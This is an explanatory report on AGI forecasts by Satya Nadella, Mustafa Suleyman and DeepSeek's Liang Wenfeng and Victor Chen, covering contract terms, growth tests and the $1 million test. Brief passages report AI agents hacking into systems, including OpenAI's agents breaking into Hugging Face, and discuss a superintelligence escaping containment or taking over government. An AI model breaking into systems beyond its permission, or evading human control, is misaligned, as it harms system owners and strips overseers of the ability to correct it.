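| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods |
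| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Nothing stated |

Willison thinks the phrase about technology progress means the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so a small part of the October arrangement might still apply. But AGI no longer affects the main payments or Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models.

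When Brockman claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the contract gave him little reason to exaggerate, because a formal declaration wouldn't have reduced OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Two years earlier, a declaration might have freed OpenAI from its largest investor. Brockman may have had other reasons to exaggerate, such as promoting a new model.

Microsoft also earns a great deal from OpenAI with or without AGI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total, in the three months to 30 September 2026.

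The contract gave Nadella a commercial reason for his remark about benchmark hacking, because the kind of declaration he was dismissing in February 2025 could have cost Microsoft billions. But his point that a company shouldn't grade its own AI would be sensible even if no money were involved.

### From "benchmark hacking" to "AGI-pilled"

Nadella spoke to Patel again in November 2025, shortly after the new deal with OpenAI. In that interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, he said that AI may be the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, but that it's still early. He noted that the Industrial Revolution had been spreading for about 70 years before it showed up in economic growth. He thought the same process might take 20 or 25 years with AI.

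This is the closest Nadella comes to naming a date. Counting from the interview, 20 to 25 years means 2045 to 2050, but he didn't say what year he was counting from, and he was talking about economic change, not about when AI would match people. The timeline also fits badly with his 10% test. In the first growth model above, an AI that takes over all computer work in 20 years produces growth of only about 5% a year. If AI spreads as slowly as Nadella expects, it will have to do far more than computer work to pass his test.

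He also thought the technology itself had to improve. He wanted Microsoft to be ready for "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" needed on the way to superintelligence, but he didn't say how long each might take.

Microsoft's spending matched this caution. In late 2024 it gave up a number of planned data-centre sites, which other companies then took. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and joined the interview, had cut his forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12 to 13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Nadella explained that he didn't want to depend on one big customer or get stuck with too many chips of one generation. He thinks a company can build ahead of demand but needs a plan for where the demand will come from. Zuckerberg, by contrast, had told investors a few weeks earlier that Meta would build for the most optimistic cases.

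The difference doesn't necessarily mean Zuckerberg expects superintelligence sooner, because Microsoft also has to put data centres in the countries where its cloud customers need them.

Dwarkesh Patel and Nadella discussed *continual learning*, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skill after training. Patel described a future in which copies of one model work in every kind of job and pool what they learn. Nadella agreed that if only one model was in wide use and could do this, it would be "game set match" and everyone else could close down. He didn't expect this to happen, because companies were already using several competing models and he thought no single one would win in every industry and every country at once.

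A year later he took the danger more seriously. Speaking to reporters after Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2026, he described himself as "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. He applied the term only to the economy and how society should organize it around AGI. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which reproduces a report from The Verge, quotes him wondering what a company is for if a model "sees anything and learns it". He said such a model could become a healthcare or financial services company, or take over the government. If only one firm was left, he told the reporter, "You are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic."

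Nadella had already told Patel in February 2025 that a democracy needs workers as well as owners to earn a return. In 2025 he also gave reasons why a single dominant model wouldn't emerge, but in 2026 he warned about what would follow if one did.

AI had improved enormously since then, which is a good reason for him to change his mind. But the AGI clause also no longer threatened Microsoft's income from OpenAI, so talking about AGI had become less risky. Anthropic had begun to compete with Office, and a reporter's question about Anthropic's new office products prompted some of these remarks. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models, so a world with only one model would badly hurt its business. His warning could still be right, but it's also what Microsoft would want customers and governments to hear.

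In other ways his view stayed the same. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, he said that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity and remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). A few days later, he was asked on the All-In podcast whether AI companies needed to slow down. 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* ("Microsoft CEO Nadella: companies must control their own AI and avoid relying too much on a single large model"), reports that he thought spreading the technology widely mattered most. He compared agents that hack into systems to a database with a bug that loses data, and said the only thing to do is stop and fix it.

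That comparison treats a misbehaving AI as an ordinary engineering problem, which fits with seeing AI as a tool. It's less convincing for the powerful model he described in November, because a model that could take over the government might be much harder to switch off than a faulty database.

Nadella still hadn't named a year for AGI by early December 2026, when he published an essay about the cost of AI. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI is already capable enough for much office work, and that companies should ask how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model. If he's right about office work, the growth he asked for in 2025 now depends less on better models than on how quickly companies reorganize around the ones they have.

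## How has Mustafa Suleyman's forecast changed?

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, now expects AI to do office work several years sooner than he once did. In December 2024 he thought AI could likely do most knowledge work in five to ten years. In February 2026 he expected AI to be able to do most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In December 2026 he expected AI to beat people at "many, if not most" such tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028.

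Suleyman's forecast has changed only for work done on a computer. His 2024 definition of AGI also included physical work, and he hasn't clearly given an earlier date for that since.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, left Google in 2022 and started the chatbot company Inflection AI. He made his earliest forecasts while running that startup, before Microsoft hired him and most of its staff in March 2024.

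### The $1 million test

In 2023 Suleyman proposed *artificial capable intelligence* (ACI) as a milestone between the chatbots of the day and AGI. ACI means AI that can carry out complex real-world goals with little supervision. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argues that Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation was nearly obsolete, and that he wanted to know what an AI could get done.

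In his test, an AI gets $100,000 and has to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI has to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person may approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. A month before the essay appeared, Fortune (2023) reported that the product idea also has to be original.

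Suleyman wrote in July 2023 that something like this "could be as little as two years away", which would have meant July 2025. He thought AI still lacked a reliable memory and the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and work through them. He also thought there should probably be a pause before anyone released such a system.

By his own account, AI missed that date. In December 2025 he said on the Moonshots Podcast that "agents don't really work yet", and he agreed to celebrate with the hosts once an AI passed the test (*moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript*, 2025). But "as little as two years" was only the near end of a range, so the miss is only weak evidence against his forecast.

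His later dates for similar milestones varied. At Davos in January 2024, he said AI would be able to create and run a business within five years, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. On the Moonshots podcast, he expected very good agents in "the next couple of years", which one host took to mean that they would start to pass the test in 2027. Two months later, he thought models would pass it during 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a summary of his Financial Times interview. By early December 2026, with a few weeks left in the year, nobody appears to have announced a pass under the 2023 conditions.

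The test is ambiguous because "make $1 million" could mean sales or profit. Suppose an AI spends all its money on stock and marketing each month and sells the goods for 25% more than it spent. After five months it has sold just over $1 million of goods but has only about $305,000. It needs 11 months to have $1 million. On the podcast, Suleyman agreed with a host who described the test as a tenfold return on investment, which is the harder version.

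An AI could also pass by luck. If 1,000 companies each gave an AI $100,000 and one of the AIs happened to pick a toy that became a craze, that AI would pass, even though the other 999 were just as capable. And few human shopkeepers can multiply their money by ten in a few months, so an AI could match a good retail manager and still fail. A better version would compare how often an AI succeeds with how often people succeed when given the same money.

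### Two to five generations of chips

In late 2024 Sam Altman claimed that AGI was achievable on current hardware. Suleyman disagreed that December in an interview with Nilay Patel, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web*. He didn't think Nvidia's GB200 chips could achieve AGI, but thought it would be "plausible at some point in the next two to five generations". He put each generation at 18 to 24 months.

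| Chip generations needed | At 18 months each | At 24 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 10 years |

The full range is therefore 3 to 10 years, or the end of 2027 to the end of 2034. Suleyman himself calculated only the later date. He also mentioned "within the next five to seven years", and he didn't want to call AGI in two years highly probable. When Nilay Patel summed this up as two to ten years, Suleyman replied that the uncertainty was too great for "any categorical declarations".

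News reports simplified his answer. The Verge's *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes* reports that AGI could take as long as ten years, which is accurate but leaves out the early end of his range. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* presents the middle of the range as a deadline. It also drops the words "I don't want to say" from his quote, which makes him seem to call AGI in two years highly probable, the opposite of what he meant.

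The calculation gives a date for the chips, and the AI would come somewhat later because companies have to install new chips in large numbers and then spend months training a model on them. Microsoft AI announced that its own GB200 cluster was running in November 2025, 11 months after the interview.

Suleyman defined AGI as a learning system that can "perform well across all human-level training environments". He included physical labour and said that much of his scepticism was about robotics. He thought AI could "likely" do most knowledge work in the next five to ten years. That range starts later than his range for AGI, at five years instead of three, even though knowledge work is the easier milestone. This is probably because he called AGI "plausible" and knowledge work "likely", and people give later dates when they want to be surer.

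### What humanist superintelligence promises and rules out

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team in November 2025, a few days after a new contract with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. Its chief scientist is Karén Simonyan, who came with Suleyman from Inflection. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the team also includes researchers hired from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

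The team's goal is *humanist superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's term for very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promises an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical care everywhere, and help with cheap clean energy. He rules out an AI without limits that acts largely on its own. In a podcast the following week, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), he said a superintelligence that can improve itself, set its own goals and act independently of people "should be the anti-goal", because it would be very hard to contain or to align with human values.

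In the essay, Suleyman says he thinks nobody has solved the problem of containing an AI that is smarter than the people controlling it and keeps improving. They would have to keep it under control forever, and so would every other company and government with such a system. An AI built for one field should be easier to contain, so he wants to get most of the benefits from a series of systems that are each superhuman in their own domain.

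His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 85% of the case challenges published in the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors reached about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. But the challenges are unusual cases written up as puzzles, whereas a doctor in a clinic mostly sees common illnesses and has to get the relevant facts from the patient first.

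Suleyman expects "medical superintelligence" in "the next few years". He describes it as expert-level performance across all of diagnosis, along with strong planning and prediction in clinics. Elsewhere in the same essay, he uses "superintelligence" to mean performance far beyond that of humans. Medical superintelligence is therefore a lower threshold, though reaching it would be very valuable, because a system could meet it by matching the best specialists in every branch of medicine.

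The plan depends on whether specialised systems can compete with general ones. Suleyman gave a reason to doubt that they can when he said on the Moonshots podcast that he was amazed models could learn logical reasoning from coding puzzles and mathematics and apply it in many other domains. If reasoning carries over, the best medical AI may be a general model with medical training. His team's first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, is also general-purpose.

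His position on self-improvement is unclear. He told Axios that performance gains would come from AI improving itself, and that "we are also pursuing RSI [recursive self-improvement], and we should". Eight days later, he listed RSI as part of the anti-goal. He may have meant that self-improvement is acceptable while people supervise each step. But he hasn't explained how much supervision would be enough, which is the main thing anyone would need to know to distinguish a humanist superintelligence from the kind he wants to avoid.

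Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft wouldn't release a superintelligence until the company was confident it could control it. He concedes in his essay that less safe systems might develop faster. If he keeps his promise to Bloomberg, other companies could have superintelligence on the date he expects while Microsoft is still testing its own.

Suleyman had expected the team to produce frontier models by November 2027 at the latest. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, which he put roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks. By December he thought Microsoft was "deliberately" two or three months behind the frontier, because leading costs so much. Six months earlier he had wanted to "set the frontier ourselves over the next few years", so staying behind may be less of a choice than he suggests.

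### The forecasts of 2026

Suleyman made his best-known forecast in the Financial Times interview in February 2026. He predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He also discussed white-collar work done at a computer, naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. He said "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027.

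According to Stellar Moments, he used the term "professional-grade AGI" for a system that can do most of what a regular professional does each day, and gave it the same 12 to 18 months. He expected teams of such AGIs to be able to run large institutions "in the next two or three years". gentic.news' *Microsoft AI CEO Predicts Professional AGI Within 2-3 Years, Redefining Institutional Operations* (2026), an AI-generated report, mistakenly applies the second forecast to professional-grade AGI. He places AI-run institutions in 2028 or early 2029.

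The white-collar forecast also changed as people repeated it. Fortune (2026) reported it as 18 months until law and business graduates were "out of luck", which is a claim about jobs. When the business media covered the forecast again in May, a sceptical comment from UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out that the original deadline was by then only 9 to 15 months away. Readers who counted "12 to 18 months" from that coverage would have put the deadline three months too late.

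In June, Nilay Patel challenged Suleyman about the forecast in *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder (unrelated to the news site The Decoder). Suleyman correctly replied that he had said "tasks", not jobs. He added that automating tasks would free people for work that needs judgement.

Even with that distinction, more jobs could be lost than he implies. Suppose ten lawyers work 40 hours a week each and AI fully automates 70% of those hours. That leaves 120 hours of work, enough for three lawyers. The firm would still need all ten only if its clients wanted more than three times as much legal work as before.

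He expected this so soon mostly because of what had happened in software. In February he said that most software engineers already used AI to produce the vast majority of their code, and he expected other professions to follow. Nilay Patel objected that a computer can test code immediately by running it, whereas lawyers learn of their mistakes from a judge. Suleyman replied that good code also takes taste and judgement, and that chatbots had reached human level in conversation by learning from how people use them, even though conversation has no automatic test.

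That reply is more convincing for some office tasks than for others. Users can tell immediately whether a summary of their email is useful, but they may not discover a badly drafted contract clause until a dispute years later. Training an AI on their reactions would therefore teach it to write contracts that look good, even if they are badly drafted.

Suleyman also bases his forecast on growth in computing power. He told Decoder that the computing used to train AI had grown a trillionfold in 15 years, and that each tenfold increase still brings a similar improvement on benchmarks. He expects another thousandfold increase in about three years. If each tenfold increase adds ten points to a score, a thousandfold increase would raise it from 50% to 80%. But he doesn't say what score on which test would show that an AI can do an accountant's job, so the trend can't be used to predict when one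 will be able to.

On 7 December 2026, Suleyman gave a new forecast at a Fortune conference. *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his prediction that AI will "exceed human-level performance" at "many, if not most" of the tasks in digital knowledge work. He thought this was "likely in '27, but certainly by '28".

Lichtenberg calls this "slightly roomier" than the February forecast. In ten months, the outer limit moved back by 4 to 16 months, from August 2027 to some point in 2028. Suleyman also changed "most, if not all" to "many, if not most". He dropped "fully automated" too, which may be the biggest change, because an AI can draft better contracts than a lawyer without fully automating the work if a lawyer still has to check and sign every one.

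### A shorter horizon or a lower threshold?

| Date | Threshold | Named date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | July 2025 at the earliest | Not met by then | Suleyman |
| January 2024 | AI creates and runs a business | By January 2029 | Open | *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions* |
| December 2024 | AGI, including physical work | "Plausible" between late 2027 and late 2034 | Open | Nilay Patel |
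| December 2024 | Most knowledge work | Late 2029 to late 2034, "likely" | Open | Nilay Patel |
| November 2025 | Human-level at most tasks | By November 2030, "quite likely" | Open | The Singju Post |
| December 2025 | An AI agent buys Christmas presents | Christmas 2026, "highly likely" | Nearly due | Bloomberg |
| December 2025 | AI sets its own goals, improves its own code and acts autonomously | By 2030, "maybe" 2035 | Partly happening already | Bloomberg |
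| December 2025 | More capable than people at most work | By 2045 to 2055, perhaps "much sooner" | Open | Bloomberg |
| February 2026 | $1 million test | End of 2026 | Due 31 December | Stellar Moments |
| February 2026 | Most white-collar tasks "fully automated" | February to August 2027 | Open | The Decoder |
| February 2026 | Teams of AGIs run large institutions | February 2028 to February 2029 | Open | Stellar Moments |
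| June 2026 | Superintelligence | "Just around the corner" | Undated | Decoder |
| 7 December 2026 | Better than people at "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks | 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open | Lichtenberg |

The dates for most of these forecasts haven't passed yet. The Christmas forecast seems fairly likely to come true, since agents that can shop already exist (Zuckerberg's orders his ingredients), although Suleyman specifically predicted that his interviewer would use one. His December 2025 forecast about autonomy looks too slow. He saw no sign then that AI was improving itself or operating autonomously, and expected this to begin in five or perhaps ten years. Seven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by September Amodei was writing that AI was helping to build its own successors. People still set the overall goals in both cases, so only part of what Suleyman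 described had happened.

Knowledge work is the fairest test of whether Suleyman's timeline shortened, because he has forecast it repeatedly in similar terms. Between December 2024 and February 2026, the near end of his range moved almost three years closer, from late 2029 to February 2027, and the far end moved more than seven years closer, from late 2034 to August 2027. A lower threshold can't explain the change, because the later forecast's "fully automated" is at least as demanding as the earlier one's work that AI could perform.

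Much of the change in Suleyman's forecast came within three months. In November 2025 he thought AI was "quite likely" to reach human-level performance at most tasks within five years, and in February 2026 he expected it on professional tasks within 18 months. Progress in coding is a good reason for some of the shift. He told Decoder in June that AI had reached human level on many coding tasks in the previous six months. His circumstances had also changed. In 2024, OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI, so it suited Microsoft for AGI to be far away. By February 2026 that risk was much smaller, and Suleyman was recruiting for a superintelligence lab. The evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

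Suleyman's forecasts for AGI differ because he lowered the threshold. In 2024 his definition required AGI to do well in every human environment, including at physical work. "Professional-grade AGI" covers only professional work, and in June 2026 he defined AGI as being "as good as most people at most things". His 2024 forecast of "up to ten years" therefore isn't directly comparable with his 2026 forecast of "12 to 18 months", since only the first was for a system that could also do physical work. When a podcast host asked him in November 2025 to imagine a kitchen in 2040, he said it would "probably" have some kind of robotic arm, which doesn't suggest that he expects AI to take over physical work soon.

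He has also lowered the threshold for superintelligence. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that the industry uses the word for AI that performs better than all humans combined at all tasks. In June 2026 he defined it as AI that dramatically exceeds people at many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself.

In the same June interview, he said both that superintelligence was "just around the corner" and that human-level performance at most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence". He also thought that AI probably needed "a couple more big breakthroughs", and that the *singularity*, in which a superintelligence improves itself faster and faster without limit, was decades away.

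### Does Suleyman agree with Nadella?

Suleyman's essay on humanist superintelligence endorses Nadella's ambition of 10% world growth, but in February 2026 the two seemed to disagree about how close AGI was. On 3 February, Blockchain.News' *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella Debate AGI Progress and OpenAI Microsoft Relationship* (2026) quoted Nadella as saying, "I don't think we are anywhere close to AGI." The quote is third-hand, from a newsletter citing Forbes. About a week later, the Financial Times published its interview with Suleyman, in which he said professional-grade AGI was 12 to 18 months away.

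They could both have been right if they meant different things by AGI. The forecast that most white-collar tasks would be "fully automated" is harder to reconcile with Nadella's view that AI might take 20 or 25 years to spread through the economy. Suppose, as before, that computer work makes up 30% of the economy, and that AI automates just over half of it in 18 months. If the people it replaces are equally productive elsewhere, the world can produce about 18% more. Adding that gain over 18 months to the usual 3% annual growth gives roughly 15% a year. If Suleyman's forecast, taken literally, came true, growth would easily pass Nadella's test by August 2027.

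Suleyman probably meant that AI would be able to do the work by then, whether or not companies were using it. The December wording makes this much clearer, because "exceed human-level performance" describes the models' ability rather than how many firms use them. Nadella wrote that month that AI was already capable enough for much office work. Both men now seem to expect very capable AI soon, and Nadella's 20 or 25 years refers to how long the economy takes to reorganise around it.

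They differ more over what a very powerful model would do to the market. In 2025 Nadella predicted that several models would share the market. The forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* goes too far in treating that prediction as disbelief in AGI itself. By late 2026 Nadella feared that one model could replace whole companies. Suleyman's plan for specialised systems under human control would avoid that outcome if every developer followed it, but Microsoft can only decide what it builds itself.

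## What has DeepSeek said about when AGI will come?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears to have given a timeline for AGI only once. In July 2024 he said it could take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. According to a leaked transcript, investors asked him about timing three times at a May 2026 meeting, and he didn't name a year.

He was much more definite about the route to AGI. He thinks AI must first be able to keep learning after training, and he admits that nobody knows how to do this yet.

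### Two, five or ten years

Liang rarely speaks in public, and outsiders know his views mostly from two interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves. In the first, from May 2023, he said DeepSeek was "going to do AGI" but gave no date (于, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, in translation). He thought large language models were probably a necessary step, because human thinking may itself be a process of putting words together. He called this a conjecture that he wanted to test out of curiosity.

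In July 2024, Waves asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, how long AGI would take. "It could be two, five, or ten years", he replied, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that even people inside DeepSeek didn't agree on a roadmap, but that the company was betting on three areas: mathematics and code, natural language, and *multimodality*, which means handling images and sound as well as text.

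Counted from the interview, Liang's three dates are July 2026, July 2029 and July 2034. The first has passed, but he could still be right because he also named two later ones. His phrase "our lifetimes" allows for a much later date, since he grew up in the 1980s and could easily live into the 2060s.

People with very different views could all have given his answer. Suppose one researcher is almost sure that AGI will arrive by 2026, another expects it around 2032, and a third thinks 2050 is most likely but wouldn't rule out 2034. All three could honestly say that it might take two, five or ten years and will come in their lifetimes.

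Liang never said how likely he thought each of the three dates was, so scoring his forecast requires adding probabilities. If he thought the dates equally likely, he would have given AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving by July 2026, and so would have thought it more likely not to arrive by then. Now that it hasn't, the chance of each remaining date should rise to one in two.

His answer did rule out the view that AGI is impossible or centuries away. He also treated two years as a real possibility, in the same year that Baidu's Robin Li said AGI was more than ten years away.

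### DeepSeek's first outside money

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise funds. He said the company's problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money.

Two years later, Liang raised outside funding for DeepSeek for the first time. The round had brought in more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, by June 2026, 林 (2026) reports in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* ("Contents of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour closed-door meeting with investors leak"). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, and the other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL, the retailer JD.com and a state AI fund. Jiang (2026) explains in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang kept control of the company by leading the round.

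The money was mainly for chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang says he would happily spend all of it on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price. The round also let DeepSeek give its staff valuable share options, which he thought had greatly reduced the risk of them leaving.

### How reliable is the transcript?

Liang spoke to investors online for 3 hours and 44 minutes on 20 May 2026. The host asked them not to pass on figures or share recordings. In July, a 42-page PDF said to be a transcript spread across the Chinese internet.

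Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, reports that the company didn't officially confirm it. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hadn't answered a Chinese newspaper's questions when the newspaper published its story. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), couldn't find the original audio after searching for it. According to a note in the PDF, software transcribed the recording and AI tidied the text, without separating the speakers, and names and numbers may contain errors.

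There are still good reasons to think the leaked account is largely genuine. An institutional investor in DeepSeek told the same Chinese newspaper that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were authentic, according to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng discuss in his meeting of 3 hours and 44 minutes?"). 姚 also points to a Bloomberg Law report from 22 May, two months before the leak, in which unnamed people described the same message to investors, that breakthrough research would come before quick profits. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a second funding round and delayed plans to list DeepSeek on the stock market, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which he would have had less reason to do if the account were forged.

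Many news reports go back to the same file, so the number of reports adds little evidence. TechNode, for example, summarised another site's report on the circulating transcript.

The most complete version is the Chinese text published by Gelonghui, a financial site. Momentum Asia translated 13 of the questions and answers into English but left out the one about how long AGI will take. elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?") has 52 quotations, which the outlet says it gathered from several sources. Their wording may differ slightly from the original. The three versions agree on the main argument.

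They are much less reliable on details. In the Chinese text, an investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching "Office" level. These are probably the transcription software's errors for Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models, though Momentum Asia explains MILES as DeepSeek's own training software. The PDF didn't separate the speakers, so somebody must have added the speakers' names in the published versions. Liang's general views, which he repeats many times over nearly four hours, are safer to rely on than any single phrase or number.

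### The search for a date

The complete Chinese text contains no date for AGI, although investors asked about timing three times. When one asked for a timeline for a breakthrough in continual learning, Liang replied that the whole world was working on it and that it would probably take many technologies. Another asked when the problem might be solved, and he said nobody had found a method that really works.

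The third question, from the meeting's chat window, was how much longer AGI would take and whether Chinese hardware could catch up in that time. After discussing Huawei's chips, Liang said that Chinese models should roughly match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps in 2026. "But it's still not AGI", he added, because he thinks AGI must at least be able to learn continually. A shorter digest, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) ("Liang Wenfeng's 30,000-character funding meeting, the best quotes"), keeps this qualification, without which "within a year or two" could easily be mistaken for an AGI forecast.

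Liang was willing to give dates for other things:

| Subject | When Liang expected it in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proof that software for Chinese AI chips works well | Within a year |
| Good supplies of high-quality training data in China | Within a year |
| Chinese models roughly matching foreign ones | Perhaps 2026, otherwise a year or two |
| DeepSeek starts training a much larger model | End of 2026 at the earliest |
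| Chip production no longer holding China back | Probably within five years |
| Continual learning | No date |
| AGI | No date |

However, he told the investors that he would definitely achieve AGI as long as the team stays together, and that other setbacks would delay it by a year or so at most. He gave no schedule to measure that delay against. The claim is bolder than his answer in 2024, when he said only that AGI would come, without promising that DeepSeek would build it.

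### The route Liang describes

Liang thinks AI already outperforms people when it has complete instructions and all the background it needs, but that in practice nobody can provide them. After a new employee has spent two months getting to know a company, a manager can just say "ask Wang to come over". The manager would have to tell an AI who Wang is, what he does and where to find him. An AI that could spend two months learning like the new employee could replace people in most jobs.

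He pictures progress as a staircase on which each step uses the ones below it:

1. **Chain of thought**, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. This was the step for 2025. It took AI past the best people at competition mathematics and programming, he says, but didn't produce AGI.
2. **Agents**, the step for 2026. He expects these to reach a limit too, still without being able to replace an employee.
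3. **Continual learning**, which he considers the next bottleneck.
4. **Self-improvement**, in which a model that can do everything people can do develops its own successor.
5. **Embodied AI**, meaning robots that can do housework and look after the elderly.

Robots come last because Liang wants AI to do most of the work of developing them. Building them now would take huge amounts of data and labour. DeepSeek also won't work on video generation or world models, because Liang thinks neither currently does much to raise the upper limit of intelligence. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models, believes nearly the opposite.

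It isn't clear where AGI belongs on the staircase. In one answer, Liang seems to make "general intelligence" a separate step after continual learning. The investor had asked whether DeepSeek would also build general intelligence, which is an odd question because the company has no other goal. Liang replied that it would be easy once continual learning was solved, but that doing it by hand now would be exhausting and poor value. He had said almost the same about embodied AI earlier in the meeting. The Chinese terms are *tongyong zhineng* (general intelligence) and *jushen zhineng* (embodied intelligence), so the transcription software may have confused them. If it did, AGI probably belongs at the fourth step. That would fit another answer, in which he said he wants an AGI without a body to help build the next model.

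Only the third step has no known method. Liang says DeepSeek has ideas that look promising but hasn't made any of them work. He compares the search to a lucky dip that anyone can enter, because it takes ideas and very few chips.

That comparison helps explain why he might not name a year. Suppose the world has a 20% chance of finding a method in any given year. The chance of finding one is then 36% within two years, 67% within five and 89% within ten. Someone who believed this could sensibly answer "two, five or ten years". If three years passed without success, they could give the same answer again, because the odds for the following years wouldn't have changed. Musk's predicted dates have also stayed about the same distance away for years, but he names a single date each time and then misses it.

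### No critical point, and no visible ceiling

An investor asked Liang whether the gradual process he described meant there was no tipping point. He replied, in Momentum Asia's translation, "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear." He believes AI can speed up AI research. DeepSeek already wants each new model to be useful to its own researchers first, and he calls this the fastest way to AGI.

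Small gains can compound, so progress could speed up a lot without any single version making a dramatic difference.

A shortage of chips could end this speedup early. Suppose DeepSeek needs three months to develop a new version, the slower end of the range Liang finds comfortable, and each version makes the next one 10% quicker to develop. If training and testing always take at least two months on the chips DeepSeek has, the fifth version reaches that limit, and later versions also take two months each.

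Liang also hasn't yet seen a limit to *scaling*, the improvement that comes from using bigger models, more data and more computing power. He says DeepSeek chooses the size of its models by what it can afford, and is nowhere near the point where making them bigger stops helping. When the investor suggested that scaling up language models would therefore be enough, Liang didn't agree and only repeated that he hadn't seen a limit. A larger model may keep getting better at everything it does now but still forget each conversation when it ends.

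His views on the route to AGI have changed since 2024. He told Waves then that DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap and that AGI might require multimodality. By 2026 he called the roadmap fairly clear and saw multimodality as a component that matters mainly for products. As his route became more specific, he stopped giving even a loose range of years. He may have learned which problem was in the way, but not how long it would take to solve.

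### Other people at DeepSeek

In November 2025 a DeepSeek researcher, Victor Chen (Chen Deli), gave a longer timeline at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* has an English version of the discussion. Chen divided the future into three periods, mostly by what would happen to jobs:

| Chen's period | Years, counted from the conference | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
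| Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | A "honeymoon phase", in which people with AI create more value than before |
| Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | AI starts to replace some jobs |
| Ten to twenty years | 2035 to 2045 | AI may replace most jobs and severely disrupt society |

Chen also mentioned "a 10 to 20 year horizon for AGI", over which he thought today's problems could be solved. If he meant that AGI will arrive in that period, the earliest date would be late 2035, more than a year after the latest of Liang's three dates. But he could have meant only that people should take a long view. Most of Chen's dates are about employment, and companies might take years to replace workers even after AI could do their jobs.

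Chen agrees with Liang about the bottleneck. He said a model can't keep learning from the world as people do because its parameters are fixed after training. But they seem to disagree about the solution. Chen wants more multimodality and embodied AI so that models can learn in realistic environments, whereas Liang leaves robots until the end. Chen also expects progress to become "discontinuous" after AI crosses certain thresholds, while Liang expects a gradual change. Liang said in 2024 that his colleagues didn't share one roadmap, and these differences suggest that may still have been true a year later.

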